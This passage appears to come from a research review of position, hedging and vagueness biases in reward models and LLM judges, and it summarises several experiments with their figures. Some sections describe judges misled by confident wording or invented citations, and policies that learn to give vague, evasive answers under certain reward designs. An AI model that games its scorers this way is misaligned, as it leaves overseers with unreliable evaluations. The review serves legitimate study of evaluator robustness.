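The effect also depends on the instructions. The original prompt divided the scale into four bands and described each one. When Aksoy and colleagues removed the bands and kept the rest of the prompt, Gemma's penalty for early negations fell from 6.0 points to 0.9. The bands may also have affected GPT-4o, which gave 78% of its ratings in the negation test at the edges of a band (25, 26, 50, 51, 75 or 76). With ratings clustered this way, an average shift of 5.3 points could come from about one document in five dropping a whole band while the others stayed where they were. Aksoy and colleagues did not test GPT-4o without the bands, and they do not explain the mechanism.

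All of these ratings measure similarity between two documents, whereas a judge grading feedback on a proof has to decide whether the feedback is correct and useful, usually without an unaltered copy to compare it with. The experiment suggests that some judges could give an error more weight near the start of a long response than near the end, but the ratings don't show how large that effect would be.

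Length may matter more than position for recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol gave a rating of 90 or more to 99% of document pairs with 15 to 19 sentences, even though a "not" had reversed one sentence in each pair. GPT-4o did so for 16%. The high scores are defensible as similarity ratings, since nearly all of the text is the same, but they would be a problem for a long review of a proof, where changing "step three holds" to "step three does not hold" reverses the verdict.

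### Rearranging traits, sources and phrases

Lists have no connectives, so they come closer to isolating the effect of position. In January 2025, Hämäläinen adapted Asch's experiment on impressions of personality for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two job candidates in each of 200 pairs had the same six traits, three favourable and three unfavourable. One candidate's description listed the favourable traits first, and the other's listed them last.

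When GPT-4o had to choose which of the two candidates to interview, in 65.5% of cases it picked the one whose favourable traits came first, and in 31% it picked the other. Gemini picked each equally often. Claude refused to choose, on the grounds that the candidates were the same.

The result changed when each model rated the candidates separately on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Model | Higher rating with favourable traits first | Higher rating with favourable traits last | Same rating |
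|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.5% | 23% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1.5% | 59% | 39.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5% | 17.5% | 77.5% |

When the separate ratings differed, all three models tended to favour the candidate whose good traits came last. This recency effect is the opposite of what Asch found in people, and of what GPT-4o showed when it chose between paired candidates. Rating candidates separately more closely matches Asch's main experiment, in which each group heard only one order.

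The coarse scale probably hid some smaller effects. Hämäläinen asked how suitable a candidate was, so the ratings measure favourability. They suggest that a judge might rate a proof more highly after a list of comments that ends with praise, but not that it would rate the feedback itself more highly. The experiment is also nearly two years old, and Aksoy and colleagues' results for GPT-4o and GPT-5.6 Sol show that newer models can behave differently.

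Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, found an effect in the other direction in a version of Gemma 4. The model read two short documents with conflicting recommendations, such as an official guideline favouring "Agile" and a team update favouring "Waterfall", and had to choose one. For each of 13 word pairs, Fitch ran all four combinations of which document came first and which word it recommended, so that a general preference for the word "Waterfall" would cancel out. The logic is the same as in the four sentences that separate position from emphasis.

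In all ten conditions that Fitch tested, Gemma was more likely to choose a recommendation when it came first, but the size of the effect varied with the wording of the documents. Moving a recommendation from second place to first multiplied the odds that Gemma would choose it by about 1.4 in the weakest condition and about 5.9 in the strongest. Labels and phrases that marked a document as an official guideline or a recent update had a larger effect than position, roughly four times as large in the condition that compared the two most cleanly.

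In Fitch's task, the model chose between conflicting sources and did not score anything. But if wording alone can change the size of a position effect this much, a test that uses only "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" could badly over- or underestimate how the same scorer treats other mixed evaluations.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 language models on benchmark questions after rearranging phrases within sentences, for example by turning active sentences into passive ones. They separately tested the effect of replacing words with synonyms. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rearranging phrases lowered accuracy by an average of 1.64 percentage points and synonyms lowered it by 7.72. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because some of the synonyms damaged the question. In one example, the correct answer "Hierarchy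 of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the name of the theory.

Kostić and colleagues measured how well models answered the questions, not how they would score a rearranged answer. They also edited only the main clause of each sentence, so they never tested the relevant change, which is moving a clause that begins with "although". Even so, the damage from synonyms is a good reason to keep every word the same when testing clause order. An experimenter who changed "step three fails" to "the third step is invalid" while moving it would not know which change had affected the score.

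### Possible causes

Researchers have used causal attention to explain effects in opposite directions. Zang argues that it makes reward models focus on the later parts of a text. Zang's attention measurements are consistent with this explanation but do not test it. Causal attention prevents an early clause from attending to a later one, but the final token can still attend to both, so the later clause need not affect the score more.

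Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Lost in the Middle*, connect the same feature with extra weight on the beginning. In their experiments, they trained small language models from scratch to recall lists of 64 items. Models that had to recall the whole list, in any order, tended to start from the beginning. Models that had to recall only the last few items did best on those nearest the end. When GPT-2 models had to do both, they recalled the two ends of the list better than the middle.

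Salvatore and colleagues trained two other kinds of model to recall whole lists, to test whether processing a text from left to right contributed to the advantage for early items. A recurrent network, which also processes its input in order, recalled early items better. T5, whose encoder lets every position draw on every other, did not. They then disrupted the layers with strong attention sinks, which are initial tokens that receive a large share of a model's attention despite carrying little meaning. This removed the advantage for early items but had no significant effect on recall of the last few.

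This is better evidence about causes than attention measurements alone, because Salvatore and colleagues changed the training task, the type of model and the attention itself. But it comes from small models that recalled lists, and T5 differs from the recurrent network in more than the direction of its attention. If the findings extend to scorers, the same architecture could favour either end of a text, depending on where the useful information was during training. A reward model might learn to rely on endings if the responses in its preference data usually end with their conclusions. Nobody seems to have tested this by training otherwise identical reward models on data with the deciding information in different places.

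Another possible cause of the recency effect is that the score is computed at the last token, right after the final clause. Fitch's findings show that this does not make a recency effect inevitable, since a language model such as Gemma also predicts its answer from the last position of the prompt, and Gemma still favoured the first document. Hämäläinen suggests a related cause for the recency effect in ratings of job candidates, which is that training a model to predict the next token may lead it to emphasise nearby tokens. This conjecture does not explain why GPT-4o favoured candidates whose good traits came first when it compared them in pairs.

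A direct test would train several reward models on the same data, changing only how each one summarises a response, and then compare their scores for the "although" sentences. Yang and colleagues already built most of the variants this test needs for *You Only Judge Once*. They tried reading the last token, averaging all the tokens, and joining, adding or subtracting the hidden states at the first and last tokens. A reward model that averages might still favour one order, because under causal attention the first clause can influence nearly every hidden state in the average, while the last clause can influence only those at the end.

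It would also help to know which clause causes a difference in score. Nikulkov points out that a reward model with meaningful intermediate scores makes this possible. The contribution of each token is the score after it minus the score before it, or

d(y_k) = r(x, y_0…y_k) − r(x, y_0…y_(k−1)),

and the final score is the score at the first token plus all the later contributions. Adding up the contributions within a clause shows how much that clause raised or lowered the score, given what came before it.

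As an invented example, suppose such a model scores "The proof is elegant, but step three fails" at 1.8 and the swapped version at 1.3, and that both start from 0.5 at the first token. In the original order, the praise might add 0.2 and the criticism 1.1. In the swapped order, the criticism might add 1.2 and the praise might subtract 0.4. The criticism would then add about the same amount in either position, and the gap of 0.5 would come mostly from the praise, which raises the score slightly when it comes first and lowers it when it comes last. Repeating the calculation for "Step three fails, although the proof is elegant" would show whether praise at the end still lowers the score when it is no longer the main point.

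## How hedges change scores

A hedge is wording that lowers a speaker's commitment to a claim, such as "I'm not sure, but" or "it is possible that". Reviewers often hedge when they suspect a mistake but have not confirmed it. Researchers have mostly tested hedges on short factual answers, which are easy to check. In those tests, reward models often scored a hedged correct answer below a plainly stated wrong one. Model judges varied widely, and the most recent ones made this error far less often.

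### Why a hedge should help a wrong answer

Fein and colleagues recommend ranking answers in this order, from best to worst: right and direct, right and hedged, wrong and hedged, wrong and direct. Under this ranking, a hedge should lower the score of a right answer and raise the score of a wrong one, or at least leave both unchanged.

An experiment on how people use hedges supports this order. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) asked 25 people hard trivia questions about capital cities and showed them only the opening words of an AI system's answer, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. Nearly 90% relied on it both when the opening was confident and when it was a plain "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, about 90% chose to look it up.

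In other parts of the study, participants gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and got nothing for looking it up. Combining these points with the reliance rates gives a rough value for each kind of answer:

| Answer | Share who rely on it | Points if they do | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, direct | 90% | +1 | +0.9 |
| Right, hedged | 10% | +1 | +0.1 |
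| Wrong, hedged | 10% | −1 | −0.1 |
| Wrong, direct | 90% | −1 | −0.9 |

The resulting order is the one Fein and colleagues recommend. Their ranking allows ties, so a scorer that ignored hedges would also satisfy it. A scorer that subtracted a fixed amount for every hedge would violate it by putting the hedged wrong answer last.

Scorers often cannot determine for certain whether an answer is right. If the probability that it is right is p, relying on it earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average. The direct version is worth 0.9(2p − 1) and the hedged version 0.1(2p − 1), so the direct version is better when p is above 0.5. If relying on a wrong answer lost three points instead of one, the average would be p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3, and the direct version would be better only when p was above 0.75. A good scorer should therefore penalise a hedge on an answer that is very likely right, reward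 one on an answer that is probably wrong, and require a higher p before favouring the direct version when mistakes do more harm.

The system's mistakes can also lower participants' scores on later questions. In one version of the game, the system gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 of 50 questions. Participants' scores stayed lower in the later rounds, even though the system's wording by then matched its accuracy.

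### How reward models score a hedged answer

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models on questions from four datasets: GSM8K-MC (grade-school maths), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), PlausibleQA (factual questions with plausible wrong answers) and BigBench (a mixture of 18 tasks). Three of the models are from the Skywork family, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time. The fourth is from the Allen Institute for AI, and the fifth is an older model built on DeBERTa. Direct answers had the form "The answer is X", and hedged answers had the form "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

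The first comparison was between a wrong answer and the same wrong answer with a hedge. The hedged version should score at least as high, but it usually scored lower:

| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.7% | 2.4% | 8.3% | 10.0% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3.3% | 6.1% | 23.9% | 16.8% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 1.8% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 10.3% |
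| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 5.6% | 28.3% | 62.6% | 8.5% |
| DeBERTa | 26.7% | 37.6% | 31.2% | 38.9% |

*How often the hedged wrong answer scored higher than the direct wrong answer.*

The second comparison has more serious consequences because it pairs a hedged right answer with a direct wrong one. The last column below gives the penalty, or how many percentage points of accuracy each reward model lost, on average, when only the right answer was hedged.

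| Reward model | GSM8K-MC | MMLU | PlausibleQA | BigBench | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 26.5% | 46.3% | 66.8% | 43.0% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 47.1% | 55.6% | 62.8% | 46.7% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 25.4% | 30.9% | 24.4% | 31.7% | 30.6 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 35.1% | 56.8% | 77.7% | 38.6% | 22.6 |
| DeBERTa | 32.0% | 46.0% | 40.1% | 42.3% | 9.4 |

*How often the hedged right answer scored higher than the direct wrong answer.*

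On grade-school maths, all five reward models favoured the direct wrong answer over the hedged right one more than half the time. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, chose the right answer about 46% of the time, averaged across its four results. Adding back the hedging penalty suggests that it would have chosen the right answer about 73% of the time without the hedge.

The same calculation puts DeBERTa's accuracy without hedges at about 50%, which is no better than guessing. It had little accuracy to lose, so its small penalty is not a sign of better judgment.

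Fein and colleagues then checked whether reward models penalised hedges less on questions they could not answer. They split the questions by whether the reward model ranked the right answer first when no answers were hedged. On MMLU, Skywork-Llama-8B scored the direct version of the right answer above the hedged version 99.7% of the time on questions it got right and 98.6% of the time on those it got wrong. On GSM8K-MC, both figures were 100%. A reward model that took the chance of error into account when scoring hedges would have shown a large gap.

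One reward model, AllenAI-Llama-8B, did show such a gap, but only on PlausibleQA. It favoured the direct version of the right answer 84.6% of the time when it had ranked the options correctly, but only 23.5% of the time when it had not. It also scored hedged wrong answers above direct ones in 62.6% of cases. On maths, however, it favoured the direct version 99.9% and 99.6% of the time. The reason for the exception is unclear, and PlausibleQA was the smallest test, with 738 questions.

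The experiment does not establish that doubt alone caused the penalties, because the hedge also added seven words to a very short answer and Fein and colleagues did not test a neutral opening of the same length. Length could matter, since the newer reward models tended to penalise long-winded correct answers in another of their tests. But those answers were about 300 words longer than the concise ones, so a seven-word prefix seems unlikely to explain a penalty of more than 20 points. The penalties nearly disappeared when the researchers removed a single direction from the reward models' hidden states, which suggests that the models treat hedging as a fairly simple feature of the wording.

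### Numbers and labels for confidence

Earlier work found a similar bias with numbers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to the end of paired responses from the benchmark RewardBench, with a prompt explaining that the number ran from 0 to 10. They then compared each response with a random high number (7 to 10) to the same response with a low one (0 to 3).

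Leng and colleagues ran their main test on ArmoRM, an ordinary reward model, and Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a language model whose preference training lets it serve as one. Both consistently favoured the high number, whether it was attached to the better or the worse response of the original pair. When the worse response had the high number and the better one had the low number, both models chose the worse response much more often than they had without numbers.

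The reward models probably generalised this bias from other signs of confidence in the responses that annotators chose, rather than learning it from direct examples. Leng and colleagues note that preference datasets generally lack both prompts that ask for a confidence score and responses that include one.

Fein and colleagues ran a related test with the words "low", "medium" and "high", because some reward models favoured particular numbers regardless of their meaning. They attached each label to the right answer, recorded which version scored highest, and checked whether the reward model had ranked the right answer first without a label. If a reward model were well calibrated, the "high" version would score highest mostly on questions where the model had ranked the right answer first. The table shows the rank correlation between the highest-scoring label and the reward model's accuracy,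 where 0 means no correlation and 1 means a perfect correlation.

| Reward model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 |

Skywork-Llama-8B had the highest correlation here but the second-largest penalty for the hedge in words. These results are compatible because a correlation does not measure a general preference for confidence. A reward model would still have a positive correlation if it gave "high" the top score on nearly every question and "medium" the top score on a few that it got wrong. The labels also came after the answer, while the hedge came before it.

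### How model judges respond to hedges

The main test of how hedges affect model judges is the EMBER benchmark, which Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* They took answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to trivia and search questions, and had GPT-4o insert either a hedge, such as "I cannot say for certain", or a confident marker, such as "I am certain". People then checked the edits. Five model judges received the question, a reference answer and the edited answer, and decided whether the edited answer was correct. The hedge should not matter, because the judge only has to compare the answer with the reference.

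| Judge | Right answer, no marker | Right, confident | Right, hedged | Wrong answer, no marker | Wrong, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 46.8% | 87.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 67.9% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 85.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 91.7% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 82.1% | 88.6% |

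*Judges' accuracy on answers from GPT-4.*

When correct answers contained hedges, Llama-3-8B's accuracy in judging them fell by about half, while Llama-3-70B's fell by three points. Model size does not fully explain the differences, since GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 19 points and the older GPT-4-turbo's rose by two. The effect also varied with the source of the answers. On correct answers from Bing, hedges lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 92.4% to 66.6% and GPT-4o's from 88.9% to 82.3%.

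Four of the five judges were more accurate on wrong answers when the answers were hedged, but this does not mean that hedges helped them find errors. Llama-3-8B, for example, rejected far more answers of both kinds, right and wrong, and became slightly worse at telling them apart. Without a marker, it rejected 5.0% of the right answers and 46.8% of the wrong ones, a difference of 41.8 points. With hedges, it rejected 52.2% and 87.2%, a difference of 35.0 points.

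Some of the rejections may be defensible. About 11% of the inserted hedges were "seems unlikely" or "I don't know". An answer that begins with "I don't know" could count as a refusal, and "seems unlikely" can come close to denying the claim. These phrases are too rare to account for most of Llama-3-8B's drop.

EMBER also includes a pairwise test, in which the judge chooses between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. Lee and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders and averaged the results.

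| Judge | No markers | Only the right response hedged | Only the right response confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0% | 46.8% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 77.3% | 58.0% | 70.4% |
| Llama-3-70B | 88.5% | 72.0% | 83.3% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 92.9% | 86.3% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4o | 93.3% | 88.3% | 90.9% |

*How often judges chose the right response.*

The middle column matches the comparison that Fein and colleagues made with reward models, and the losses cover a similar range, from 5.0 to 30.2 points. The last column is a control that their experiment lacked. Confident markers also lowered accuracy, by about a third to a half as much as hedges did. Part of the penalty may therefore come from adding any comment about certainty. Some of the comments were also clumsy, such as one stating that five seconds "is very confidently the same as" 5,000 milliseconds.

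Hedges can count more heavily against a response when neither response is clearly wrong. Lee and colleagues had Llama-3-70B compare ordinary responses from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo. It favoured GPT-4o in 58.6% of cases, but in only 22.8% after they added hedges to GPT-4o's responses. Anyone using this judge to choose a model would then have picked the weaker one. Mixed evaluations are probably closer to this case than to trivia questions, because two pieces of feedback on a proof can both be acceptable and differ mainly in wording.

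### Confident wording and newer judges

The judges in EMBER are now more than two years old. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (Yin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test using 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. A language model rewrote each wrong answer assertively, with phrases such as "It is definitively established that", and each right answer tentatively. Judges then chose between the two. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 99.0% of the time, Google's Gemma 4 26B A4B 92.8%, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 92.4%.

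Yin and colleagues did not test the same answers in neutral wording, so the exact effect of the rewriting is unknown. But because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, the rewriting can have lowered Claude's accuracy by at most 1.0 percentage point, Gemma's by at most 7.2, and gpt-oss's by at most 7.6. A warning about confident phrasing raised the accuracy of both Gemma and gpt-oss by 3.6 points, so the wording probably caused at least some of the mistakes.

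In EMBER's most comparable condition, where the right response was hedged and the wrong one confident, accuracy ranged from 52.2% for Llama-3-8B to 90.3% for GPT-4o. The newer judges did better, but the two tests used different questions, and TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, so the newer models may have seen its answers in training. Its questions were still hard enough to reveal a bias. When Yin and colleagues added invented citations to the wrong answers instead of a confident tone, accuracy fell much further, to 78.8% for Claude and 51.0% for Gemma.

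Tone still affects smaller judges. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five older open models with seven to nine billion parameters. They made one of two summaries more assertive without changing its facts. Under a plain judging prompt, this raised the probability that the judge would choose that summary by about 0.04 to 0.11. Asking the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency did not reduce the effect, and the increase was 0.08 to 0.14. The paper gives no margins of error, so the smallest increases may be noise.

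These results seem to conflict with EMBER, where confident markers lowered accuracy. The type of edit may explain the difference, since Lee and colleagues inserted explicit statements of certainty, while Tapwal and colleagues made the tone firmer. A judge could give a lower score to an answer that includes "my certainty level for this answer is high" and still give a higher score to a summary that makes its points without qualification.

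Model judges show signs of improvement, but reward models so far do not. The four newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested had penalties of 22.6 to 30.6 points. One possible reason is that a reward model outputs its score directly, while a recent judge can work out the answer before giving a verdict. This explanation is untested, because no experiment here compared the two kinds of scorer on the same hedged answers.

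### Do people penalise hedges too?

Lee and colleagues also gave their trivia task to people. Nine annotators, in three groups, judged 100 answers. Their accuracy was 87.3% when the answers had no marker, 87.3% with a confident marker and 87.0% with a hedge. With about 300 judgments for each version, the test could have missed an effect of a few points, but not one as large as Llama-3-8B's. The annotators agreed least on the hedged answers, so the hedges may have made some cases harder to decide.

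Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people do respond to tone. They instructed language models to write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides in either an authoritative or a cautious, uncertain tone. One group of crowdworkers rated overall quality from 1 to 5, a second marked errors, and a third rated how assertive each text was. The researchers then carefully checked a sample of the texts themselves.

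The cautious texts received the lowest quality ratings. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68 across the texts. The crowdworkers also missed more factual errors in assertive texts than in cautious ones. They marked factual errors more often in the cautious texts than in texts written without instructions about tone, although the researchers' own checks found fewer errors in the cautious texts.

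Besides changing the tone, the instruction to be cautious raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. The researchers left refusals out of their error analysis, but the remaining cautious texts also tended to be shorter. Hosking and colleagues point out that the correlation does not establish a cause, since better texts may simply sound more assertive. The mismatch between the crowdworkers' error counts and the researchers' is stronger evidence, because both groups counted errors in the same kinds of text.

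The two studies probably differ because of what the raters could check. The annotators in EMBER had the correct answer and only had to compare the response with it. The crowdworkers had to find factual errors without the correct answer, which takes effort, so they may have used tone as a shortcut. In the trivia experiment by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, participants did not see the answer, so they had little besides the opening words to judge by.

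When a rater cannot check an answer, relying on the hedge is reasonable up to a point. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues also had nine language models from 2023 answer MMLU questions, and 53% of the confidently worded answers were right, compared with 32% of the hedged ones. A hedge was therefore evidence of a mistake, although nearly half of the confident answers were also wrong. Relying on the hedge is not justified when a judge has the reference answer or a reward model can already identify the right one, because the hedge then adds little information about whether the answer is right.

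The studies suggest a plausible source for the penalties in reward models. Annotators who create preference data usually have no reference answer, so they are in a position more like that of Hosking and colleagues' crowdworkers than EMBER's annotators. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues examined such datasets and report that the annotators were biased against expressions of uncertainty. A reward model trained on these choices could learn to penalise hedges in general, including hedges on answers that it can assess. Confirming this would require training reward models on data with and without the annotators' bias and comparing the penalties. (Vague answers that avoid committing to any claim are a separate problem, since they can sometimes score well.)

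### Hedges at the beginning and at the end

The hedge that Fein and colleagues used is itself a sentence of the form "P but Q", with the doubt first and the answer second:

- I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 53.
- I think the answer is 53, but I'm not entirely sure.

The two sentences contain the same words, though on Ducrot's account of "but", the first gives more weight to the answer and the second to the doubt. Fein and colleagues tested only the first order, so the penalties they found combine the effect of expressing doubt with the effect of putting it first. The second sentence should score even lower than the first if reward models follow the emphasis or give extra weight to the end of a text, and higher if they give extra weight to the beginning.

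Leng and colleagues found that a sign of doubt at the end of a response can also lower its score. But the sign was a low number on a separate line, which differs from a hedge in too many ways for us to tell whether its position made the effect larger or smaller.

EMBER contains hedges at both the beginning and the end of responses, such as "I'm not sure, but" and "but I'm not completely certain". The benchmark's main results group responses by the type of marker and do not separate the two positions. Lee and colleagues published their data, so other researchers could separate them, but the comparison would not isolate the effect of position. GPT-4o put each marker where it seemed to fit, so some phrases probably appear more often at the beginning and others at the end. Moving the same hedge within the same answer would be a better test.

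Even then, some difference between the two orders could be justified. A reader who is told the answer and then the doubt may be more likely to check it. That is useful if the answer is wrong and a waste of time if it is right. Assuming that readers follow "but" in this way, the recommended ranking expands to six steps:

1. right and direct
2. right, with the doubt first
3. right, with the doubt last
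4. wrong, with the doubt last
5. wrong, with the doubt first
6. wrong and direct

A good scorer would therefore give the doubt-first order a higher score when the answer is right and the doubt-last order a higher score when it is wrong. A scorer that gave the same order a higher score in both cases would be responding to the order itself rather than to its likely effect on the reader. Testing versions with "although", such as "Although I'm not entirely sure, I think the answer is 53" and "I think the answer is 53, although I'm not entirely sure", would also help separate the effect of emphasis from that of position.

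In a mixed evaluation, a hedge often applies to only one of the two claims. In "The proof is elegant, but I'm not sure step three works", the praise is direct and the criticism is hedged. This reply should score lower than one with a direct criticism if step three fails, but higher if the step is sound, because a hedged criticism is less likely to make the student rewrite a valid step. None of these experiments tested hedges on one half of a mixed evaluation. But on grade-school maths, the four newer reward models favoured the direct wrong answer over the hedged one at least 94% of the time. If the same holds for feedback, they would score a confident false criticism of step three above a tentative one.

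## Why vague and qualified answers can still score well

Scorers often mark an answer down for "I'm not sure", yet some of them favour answers that commit to very little. These findings are compatible, because an answer can avoid commitment without expressing any doubt. Suppose a student asks whether step three of a proof is valid. A reply can stop short of a plain yes or no in at least four ways:

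| Kind of reply | Example | What would prove it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stated doubt | I'm not sure, but I think step three fails. | A proof that step three holds |
| Condition | Step three holds if f is continuous. | A continuous f for which the step fails |
| Vagueness | Step three raises important questions of rigor and clarity. | Almost nothing |
| Refusal | I can't check proofs, so please ask your instructor. | Nothing about the step itself |

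A reply that expresses doubt still gives the student a claim to check. Adding a condition narrows the claim and may make the reply more useful, because the student now knows to check whether f is continuous. The vague reply sounds confident but gives the student nothing to check, and the refusal makes no claim about the proof.

Fein and colleagues' results on hedges apply only to stated doubt. A scorer that penalizes "I'm not entirely sure" won't necessarily penalize "raises important questions", which is vague but expresses no doubt.

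### How reward models treat vague answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested vagueness on 100 questions, most of them about language-processing research. GPT-4o answered each question, then rewrote its answer to cover more topics with little detail on any of them. It then made this vague version concrete by going deeper into the most relevant topic, at roughly the same length. The scorers compared only the two rewrites, not the original answer.

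The second rewrite is necessary because rewriting tends to change more than the intended feature. A model that makes an answer vaguer may also smooth its grammar or alter its tone, so comparing the result with the original would mix the effects of these changes on the score with the effect of vagueness. Comparing two rewrites should largely cancel out these side effects.

The study reports two rates. The preference rate, which the researchers call skew, is the share of pairs in which a scorer favours the vague version. The miscalibration rate is the share of pairs in which the scorer's choice differs from the majority choice of three human annotators. A scorer can have the same preference rate as people and still have a high miscalibration rate. If people and a scorer each favour the vague version in 30 of 100 pairs, but never in the same pair, both preference rates are 30% and the miscalibration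 rate is 60%.

On average, four reward models favoured the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in more than half. Choosing at random would disagree with the majority about half the time, so the reward models were no better than chance at predicting which version people would choose. Three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) also favoured vague answers more often than people did.

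Three of the paper's authors made the human choices, because the questions required specialist knowledge. They knew what the study was about and may have been more alert to vagueness than an ordinary reader. They also disagreed with each other fairly often. The published agreement rate of 85.7% counts a two-to-one vote as two-thirds agreement, which implies that they were unanimous on about 57% of the pairs.

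A more serious problem is that the vague versions were also broader. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' printed example, the vague answer covers eight labelled topics, while the concrete one explains a few developments in prose. In another part of the study, the same reward models favoured the more structured of two answers 89.5% of the time, so headings and coverage may account for some of the 61%. Factual errors may also have contributed, because GPT-4o had to supply the extra details in the concrete versions, and a scorer that detected a wrong detail could correctly have scored the vague answer higher.

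The researchers suggest that scorers may favour vague statements because annotators find them harder to prove wrong and so penalise them less in the training data. An annotator can check whether "step three divides by zero" is wrong but will struggle to find an error in "step three raises questions of rigor". This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

### When only false claims cost points

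The conjecture has a simple logic behind it. Suppose a scorer adds g points for every true claim, subtracts c points for every false one and gives nothing for a vague remark. A claim with probability p of being true is then worth

p · g − (1 − p) · c

points on average, and making it pays only if p is greater than c / (g + c). When true claims earn nothing, the threshold is 100%, and the best strategy is to say nothing that could turn out to be false.

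Designers of training rewards therefore expect a policy to become evasive unless something discourages it. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes several precautions against this in training a model to write image captions. A judge lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference caption, checks each one against the image and records the errors in both captions. Omitted details count as errors, though less serious ones than false claims. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because full marks would inflate the scores of short or noncommittal captions. The judge must also treat "red or orange" as an error when the image clearly shows red, but not when the colour is hard to make out.

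The last precaution is a penalty for ambiguous wording. A program counts phrases such as "possibly", "seems" and "hard to tell", along with some uses of "A or B", and multiplies the reward by

exp(−0.1 · max(0, n − q)),

where n is the number of phrases and q is a free allowance of one for every 90 words. A 180-word caption with five such phrases is three over its allowance, so it keeps e^(−0.3), or about 74%, of its reward.

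This penalty is large compared with the penalty for an error. One version of the reward compares the caption's errors with those of the reference and gives 0.5 when they are equal. If the judge has already found ten differences, then under the default settings one more major false claim lowers the reward by 0.05, one more omitted detail by about 0.039, and one hedge over the allowance by about 0.048. Even if the judge accepts that hedge, it raises the expected reward only when the hedged claim is more than 95% likely to be false. In that case, omitting the detail would lower the reward less than hedging.

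The penalty reduced hedging from 1.75 to 0.89 ambiguous phrases per hundred words. False claims per caption barely changed, at 1.60 without the penalty and 1.52 with it, and omissions rose only from 0.76 to 0.80, so the extra hedges do not seem to have prevented many errors. This comparison of two trained models on 160 images shows that the penalty discourages hedging, but it does not show that training without the penalty encourages it.

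There is better evidence that a policy can learn to say less. When the judge gave each caption a single grade from 0 to 10, training reduced false claims but also shortened the captions and increased omissions. The judge's instructions were to consider coverage and penalise strategic hedging, but also to penalise false claims more than omissions.

A penalty based on a list of hedging phrases can catch stated doubt but not vagueness. "Possibly a red scarf" counts towards the penalty and "an item of clothing" does not, although the judge might still record the missing colour as an omission. The penalty is also the same whether or not a hedge is justified. In feedback about proofs, a similar penalty would apply equally to "step three possibly fails" whether the reviewer had good reason for doubt or was avoiding a verdict.

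### Qualification and assertiveness in ordinary comparisons

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger and more varied set of responses, with 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. Most pairs had a label for the better response, based on a person's choice, an AI model's choice or a benchmark's criteria, depending on the dataset. For each of 87 attributes, such as specificity and hedging, 21 model judges chose the response in each pair that had more of it. They made every comparison twice, once with the responses in each order.

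| Attribute | Coverage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 37.7% | 75.2% |
| Assertiveness | 48.7% | 64.9% |
| Qualification | 48.2% | 64.6% |
| Specificity | 64.6% | 64.1% |
| Acknowledgment of limitations | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| Uncertainty expression | 32.2% | 55.7% |
| Hedging | 35.1% | 54.3% |
| Refusal tendency | 19.0% | 48.9% |

Coverage is the share of pairs in which a judge chose the same response in both orders, averaged over the judges. Accuracy, reported for the median judge, is the share of those consistent choices in which the response with more of the attribute was also the one the dataset labelled as better. An accuracy of 50% would mean no association. For qualification, coverage was 48.2% and accuracy was 64.6%, so when judges chose consistently, the response they found more qualified was usually the one labelled as better.

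Assertiveness and qualification have almost the same accuracy, and a statement can have both. For example, "Step three holds if f is continuous" is assertive and qualified because it states a limited claim without doubt. Expressions of doubt have a weaker association with the label, and refusals have almost none.

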